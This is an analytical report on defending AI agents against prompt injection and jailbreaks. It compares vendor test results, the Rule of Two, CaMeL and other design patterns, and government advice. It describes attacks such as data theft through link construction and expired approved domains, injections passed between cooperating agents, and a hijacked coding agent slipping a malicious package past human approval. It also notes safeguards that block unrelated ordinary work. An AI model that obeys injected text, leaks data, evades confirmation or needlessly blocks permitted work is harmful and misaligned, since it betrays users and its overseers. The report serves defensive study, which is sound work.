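Most of the detailed public figures come from Anthropic. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of use: tools, coding, operating a computer and browsing. OpenAI reported a single score for one kind, and Google published none. Readers can therefore learn more about Anthropic's failures than about its competitors', but this isn't evidence that its models fail more often.

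The Anthropic results show how much a layer's value depends on the model it protects. In coding tests, adding probes cut the success rate per attempt from 7.03% to 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.56% to 0.18% for Opus 5, a reduction of about 70% for both. For Claude Mythos 5, the rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11, which may be chance. No single figure for the share of attacks that probes block would be accurate for all three models.

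The attacker in the coding tests had practised on earlier models before Anthropic ran it against the new ones. Some of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 could therefore come from the attacks being out of date.

The most impressive result is for browsing. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines probes on incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Professional testers supplied attacks for 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. With auto mode, one attempt succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5.

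Anthropic says the two layers "fail independently" because one checks incoming data and the other checks actions. That is a sensible design and would explain the result, but the published figures compare only no safeguards with both together, so they can't show whether the layers fail independently. Yang's two judges also looked like separate layers, but counting the cases both missed showed that their failures were not independent. The test found no failures in 129 scenarios, but around 2% of similar scenarios could still have a weakness.

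Earlier browser tests show why counting layers of defence can mislead. Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Both sets of safeguards added protection around the model, but the older set barely reduced the success rate.

Results for one kind of use also don't reliably predict results for another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers eventually succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In the July tests of computer use, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one of 14 scenarios, with or without probes.

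### When one safeguard hands over to another

Some safeguards redirect a request instead of blocking it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model sold in two forms. Fable is available to everyone, while Mythos has some restrictions lifted and is limited to approved users. When Fable's safeguards flag a query, for example about cybersecurity, an older and less capable model answers. At launch in June this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including some with harmless requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the company still had one model with two levels of safeguards in November.

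When a system falls back to an older model, that model becomes part of the defence and brings its own weaknesses. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the September version, reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model, so testing the main model alone would have missed them all. The attacks may still have done less harm than they would have on the stronger model. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 describes a similar trade-off. With a fallback to Opus 4.8, the system behaved slightly worse on some measures, but Anthropic considered it safer overall because the older model can do less.

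Safeguards can also hinder ordinary use. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a benchmark of command-line tasks because cybersecurity safeguards interrupted work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Developers sometimes report how often a defence blocks one known attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned to the market in July with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak behind earlier US export controls "in over 99% of cases". This is evidence that Anthropic fixed that particular problem, but it isn't an estimate of how well the classifier would block a jailbreak its developers haven't seen.

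### Measuring hours instead of percentages

British government testers often measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak. For certain kinds of harmful request, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Unlike the formula for repeated attempts, this measure includes learning, because experts spend that time finding out what works.

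Protection can be uneven within one product. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's red-team lead described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. The lead attributed improvements in protection to developers' effort, including separate classifiers around the model, rather than to models becoming more capable.

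In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the same team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT after about six hours. That is a real obstacle for a casual user but a minor one for the group behind the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. The six hours were also spent finding the jailbreak, and if the method works for other requests, using it again may take only minutes until the developer finds and blocks it.

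## Whether the chain view changes what to defend first

If a skilled team can get past a leading model's refusals in about six hours, a company with money for one more safeguard can try to make that take longer or limit what happens afterwards. In their essay on the promptware chain, Brodt and colleagues recommend the second, because they think nobody can fix prompt injection in current models. Even if they are right about injection, their advice helps only where an attack has later steps and blocking them costs less than making entry harder.

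### Defences at each stage

Brodt and colleagues also sorted published defences into 21 classes and recorded which stages of the chain each one addresses. They conclude that researchers have concentrated on injection and jailbreaking. No class addresses reconnaissance, three address lateral movement, and three address command and control. One of the three for command and control is the same kind of filter that screens incoming text.

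The amount of research behind each class shows this imbalance better than the number of classes does, because the final stage, actions on objective, has seven classes. The table of defences cites 19 works on jailbreaking and three on lateral movement.

The thinly defended stages have also been less common in attacks so far, so defending them may not be urgent. Of the 36 attacks in the survey, 11 included lateral movement, two included command and control, and one included reconnaissance. Attackers may use these stages more as agents gain more connections.

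The review's other main conclusion is that strong prevention makes a system less useful. Brodt and colleagues base this on the only three classes of defense they count as prevention: separating instructions from data, running actions in a sandbox, and enforcing programmable policies. They rate the first two as seriously restrictive, while the effect of the third depends on the policy. They ran no experiments, so the ratings below are their judgements.

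| Measure | What it limits | Loss of usefulness | Work to install | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege tool access | spread through the agent's tools | medium | high | medium |
| Isolation of sensitive data sources | spread to protected data | low | medium | high |
| User confirmation | memory writes and risky actions | medium | medium | low |
| Regular memory resets | persistence | high | high | low |
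| Sandboxing of actions | the final harm | high | high | low |
| Filter on incoming text | entry | low | low | high |
| Marking outside text as data | the model obeying that text | low | low | low |

The last two rows are early measures, included for comparison. They are the easiest to install, which may partly explain why they are so popular.

### How the later measures work

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. David C cites a simple version from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email then couldn't open its owner's files, whatever the email said. But it also couldn't check the owner's calendar to reply, which is the kind of task people want an email assistant to do.

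Permissions can also be too broad within a single tool. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a standard file-search command that can also run code on the files it finds. An agent that only needs to search should get a tool that only searches. Checking the agent's login is not enough either, because a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there (OpenAI, *Agent security in the enterprise*, 2026).

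Isolation runs the agent's actions in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps them away from other systems. As the OpenClaw example showed, a sandboxed agent may still be able to leak data by email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how a check on each tool call that considers where the data came from can help.

Confirmation requires a person to approve a risky action before it happens. It can stop an attack even when the model is completely fooled, but only if the person notices something wrong. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. They also describe how a hijacked coding agent could avoid an obvious request for approval by adding a reference to a malicious package to the code, so that the programmer installs the package when the program fails to run. Confirmation is therefore most useful when requests are rare and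 the danger is visible, as with a payment to an unfamiliar account.

A developer can require approval for each new memory an assistant stores, and can also wipe its memory regularly. Wiping removes hostile instructions that got past other checks, but also deletes what the owner wanted the assistant to remember.

Limits on outbound data block the last step of a theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests that a travel assistant should visit only web addresses returned by trusted sources, never addresses it constructs itself. That would stop an attacker from getting the agent to write private data into an address, which is how ShadowLeak worked. But a list of approved destinations needs upkeep. In ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, researchers showed that an attacker could pay $5 for an expired domain that was still on the approved list and receive customer records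 there.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's rule combines several of these measures. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check should supervise the agent. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property includes changing things as well as sending data out, so it also covers attacks that delete or alter important records.

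Meta gives three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Trusting certain senders protects less than it seems to, because an email worm like Morris II could reach its next victim in a message from a close friend.

Meta treats a new session with an empty context window as a fresh start, but an assistant with long-term memory could save instructions while browsing the web and recall them in a later session where it has private data and can send email. A developer following the rule would have to treat saved memories as untrusted input or control what the assistant can save.

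Meta gives no measurements of how well the rule works, and warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. But the rule is a useful quick test because someone can apply it to a proposed agent without knowing which model the agent will use.

### Design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues begin with a stricter principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose six designs that give up some flexibility:

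- **Action selector:** the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- **Plan, then execute:** the model chooses its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns something very limited, such as yes or no.
- **Dual model:** one model has tools but never sees untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools.
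- **Code, then execute:** the model writes a program for the task, and the program then handles the untrusted text.
- **Context minimisation:** the application removes the user's own words from the context window before the model writes its answer.

These designs limit what an injection can do but don't remove its influence. Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss. If the agent plans before reading the calendar, an injection in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change the contents of the email. In a map-reduce design that looks for invoices, an injection in a file can cause that file to be misclassified as an invoice, but it can't make the agent send other files.

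The researchers discuss how the patterns would apply to ten kinds of application. For a coding agent, their safest design lets the agent see outside code only as a strictly formatted description, with method names limited to perhaps 30 characters. An attacker would struggle to fit working instructions into that format, but the agent would also lose the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

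### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, follows the code-then-execute pattern. One model sees the user's request and writes a program that lists the steps. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can apply security rules before each tool call. Hostile text may affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new step.

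In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on systems in which one agent delegates work to others, running 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting. The last column shows results for their own extension, which also separates instructions from data when agents communicate.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
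|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered its completion rate on a separate set of 112 professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

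These figures suggest that a company using a strong model would lose a noticeable amount of useful work to CaMeL and prevent very few attacks, because attacks on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 hardly ever succeeded without it. But the benchmark used known attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's 0% may reflect the choice of attacks, since in large-scale tests, attackers who adapt have succeeded against every frontier model tested. CaMeL's limits apply whether or not the model detects an attack, so its main benefit is protection against new attacks, and a benchmark of old attacks can't measure that benefit.

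The loss of usefulness varies between tests. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. The adaptation, which the test required, may have made CaMeL perform worse.

How much usefulness an agent loses also depends on how strict the rules are, so a developer who wants to limit its actions can choose how much to give up. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. One policy forbids consequential tool calls once untrusted content is in the context, much as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle requires. Agents completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under that policy, 62.5% under one based on where data came from, and 83.7% with only the benchmark's built-in defence.

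CaMeL also has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated one with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A database agent returned records that contained hostile instructions. The coordinating agent summarised them in its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent then wrote a program that sent job applicants' data to the attacker as well as to the intended recipient. The researchers' extension closes this route but reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of how information flows through agents, reports other holes in CaMeL's defences.

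It isn't obvious whether CaMeL is an early or a late defence. Brodt and colleagues list it under initial access, although the hostile text still enters the system and CaMeL limits what the text can do there. David C cites the same work when recommending limits on actions. Someone who follows advice to "shift effort to later stages" could therefore end up adding more of what their review counts as an entry defence.

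### When there is little left to block

Some attacks have almost no steps after the first few. If someone jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for making a weapon, the answer itself is harmful, and there is no tool call to block or memory write to approve. A classifier can check the answer before the user sees it, but otherwise the defence depends on the model refusing. The Rule of Two doesn't help here, and Meta says it isn't meant to protect against AI giving attackers new abilities.

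A test of another defence shows a milder version of the problem. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system that stopped all but one of the injections in AgentDojo and was about as useful as CaMeL. In the one that succeeded, a user asked the agent to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but repeated the attacker's recommendation when it quoted the reviews. The researchers blame the benchmark's scoring, because their policy allows public reviews to reach the user. Their explanation is reasonable, but the user still saw the attacker's recommendation and might follow it.

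Better design can sometimes help even when the harm lies in the model's answer itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their official leaflets. The leaflets are trustworthy, but a user could persuade the model to give an illegal or incorrect answer. The application could use the model only to find relevant passages and display them word for word. The user could no longer get it to invent medical advice, though they could still manipulate the search into leaving out a warning. The chatbot would also become less flexible, so its developer might reasonably prefer to rely more on the model's refusals.

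Of the 36 attacks in the survey, 14 had three stages or fewer. The harm consisted entirely of what the model wrote in only three of those 14. The others included data theft, running an attacker's code and transferring money, all of which limits on actions could address. None of the 14 involved persistence, command and control, or lateral movement, which is a reason not to defend those middle stages first. But the short attacks give little reason to concentrate on the early steps and neglect the last one.

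The low effort required is a stronger argument for beginning early. Marking outside text as data takes little work, and David C says that even putting it inside simple tags can make injection harder. Switching models can also improve resistance, as Anthropic's browsing tests of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed. By contrast, CaMeL needs a full description of what every tool returns before it can work well. It makes sense to make the easy early improvements first, as long as nobody uses them to justify giving the agent more access.

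### Ways of choosing a link

An attack graph gives the most direct way to choose what to defend first, because the defender can look for the least burdensome way to block every path to the attacker's goal. In general, this favours neither early nor late steps. Read-only access to a database hardly limits an agent that only reports on bookings, but it would prevent an agent that makes bookings from doing its job.

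Another approach is to find the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or knowledge. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, which covers the use of AI to attack ordinary computer systems. They analysed over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical attack chains, including phishing and malware. They then used records of past intrusions and experts' estimates to find the bottlenecks.

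A bottleneck gives the defender a better chance to disrupt the attack, but it is also where AI could help an attacker most. Finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, so a model that does much of that work could make a rare kind of attack common. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore measure whether models reduce the effort needed to get past bottlenecks, and suggest that defenders use the results to set priorities. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is long out of date, and the tests need repeating as models improve.

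In an attack on an AI application, the step that is hardest for the attacker can also be the easiest for the defender to block. In EchoLeak, the hardest step was getting the data out, and a better link filter would have blocked it. In other attacks, these may be different steps. Writing an injection that reliably fools a model may be the hardest part, but the attacker can reuse a successful one against many victims, and the defender may have no easy way to make the model more resistant. A hard step is most useful to a defender when the attacker has to repeat it for each victim.

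Many security teams start with severity scores instead. Brodt and colleagues' references list scores of 9.4 out of 10 for ForcedLeak and 9.6 for CamoLeak, which stole secrets through GitHub's coding assistant. A company can correctly conclude from these scores that both flaws are urgent, but not which link in the attack chain to break. In ForcedLeak, renewing a domain or removing it from the approved list would have blocked the route the researchers used to get data out.

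Each score usually covers a single flaw, so scoring can also miss a dangerous combination like the one at Cline. A company could score complete attack routes as well as separate flaws. This would take more work, but the company would only need to do it for routes that lead to something valuable.

### What governments advise

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of prompt injection. For design, he emphasises limits on what the system can do that don't depend on a language model. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool. He also warns against relying on filters for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

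The same post recommends watching for failed tool calls. An attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right, so these failures may reveal the attack before it works. Hutchins and colleagues used the kill chain in a similar way, when evidence from early attempts helped them catch a later one.

Six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have also published joint advice, which CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information.

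One of its scenarios shows why. A company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker can then use the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments, and the records look legitimate because a trusted agent made the changes. Tighter permissions would limit the damage even if the company never noticed the compromised tool.

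The agencies also want system designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They recommend that a person review any request to delete logs and that agents be unable to alter logs. In their conclusion, they put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

This advice supports the case for limiting what an attacker can do after a break-in, but the agencies don't tell organisations to spend less on entry defences. They also recommend injection filters, adversarial training and overlapping layers of protection, but they don't rank these measures, so a company that can't afford them all gets little help in choosing. Their clearest priority is to keep agents away from sensitive work, which would also rule out many of the uses that companies want agents for.

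Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports similar advice from the British agency, which tells organisations to start small, monitor agents for unusual behaviour and plan how they would respond to a failure.

### Evidence from real incidents

No published study appears to show that moving defensive effort from early to later steps in the chain has reduced real incidents. The CaMeL results come from simulated tasks. Brodt and colleagues reviewed defences without testing them, and Meta gives no incident figures for its rule.

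Such a study would be difficult. Researchers would need to compare similar organisations that had chosen different priorities, or follow the same organisations before and after they changed priorities. They would also need to know about attacks that the victims missed. Models, tools and attackers' methods would keep changing during the study. The Five Eyes agencies say that gaps in current testing make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably, and measuring how a choice of priorities affects incidents is harder still.

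SQL injection is the nearest comparison, and its history doesn't support defending the later steps first. David C says that those attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults and better methods. Much of that improvement came from a real fix for the first step, which language models still lack. The better defaults also meant that developers no longer had to remember to add the protection themselves. Companies that sell agents could take the same approach to later-stage limits by shipping agents with narrow permissions that customers must choose to widen.
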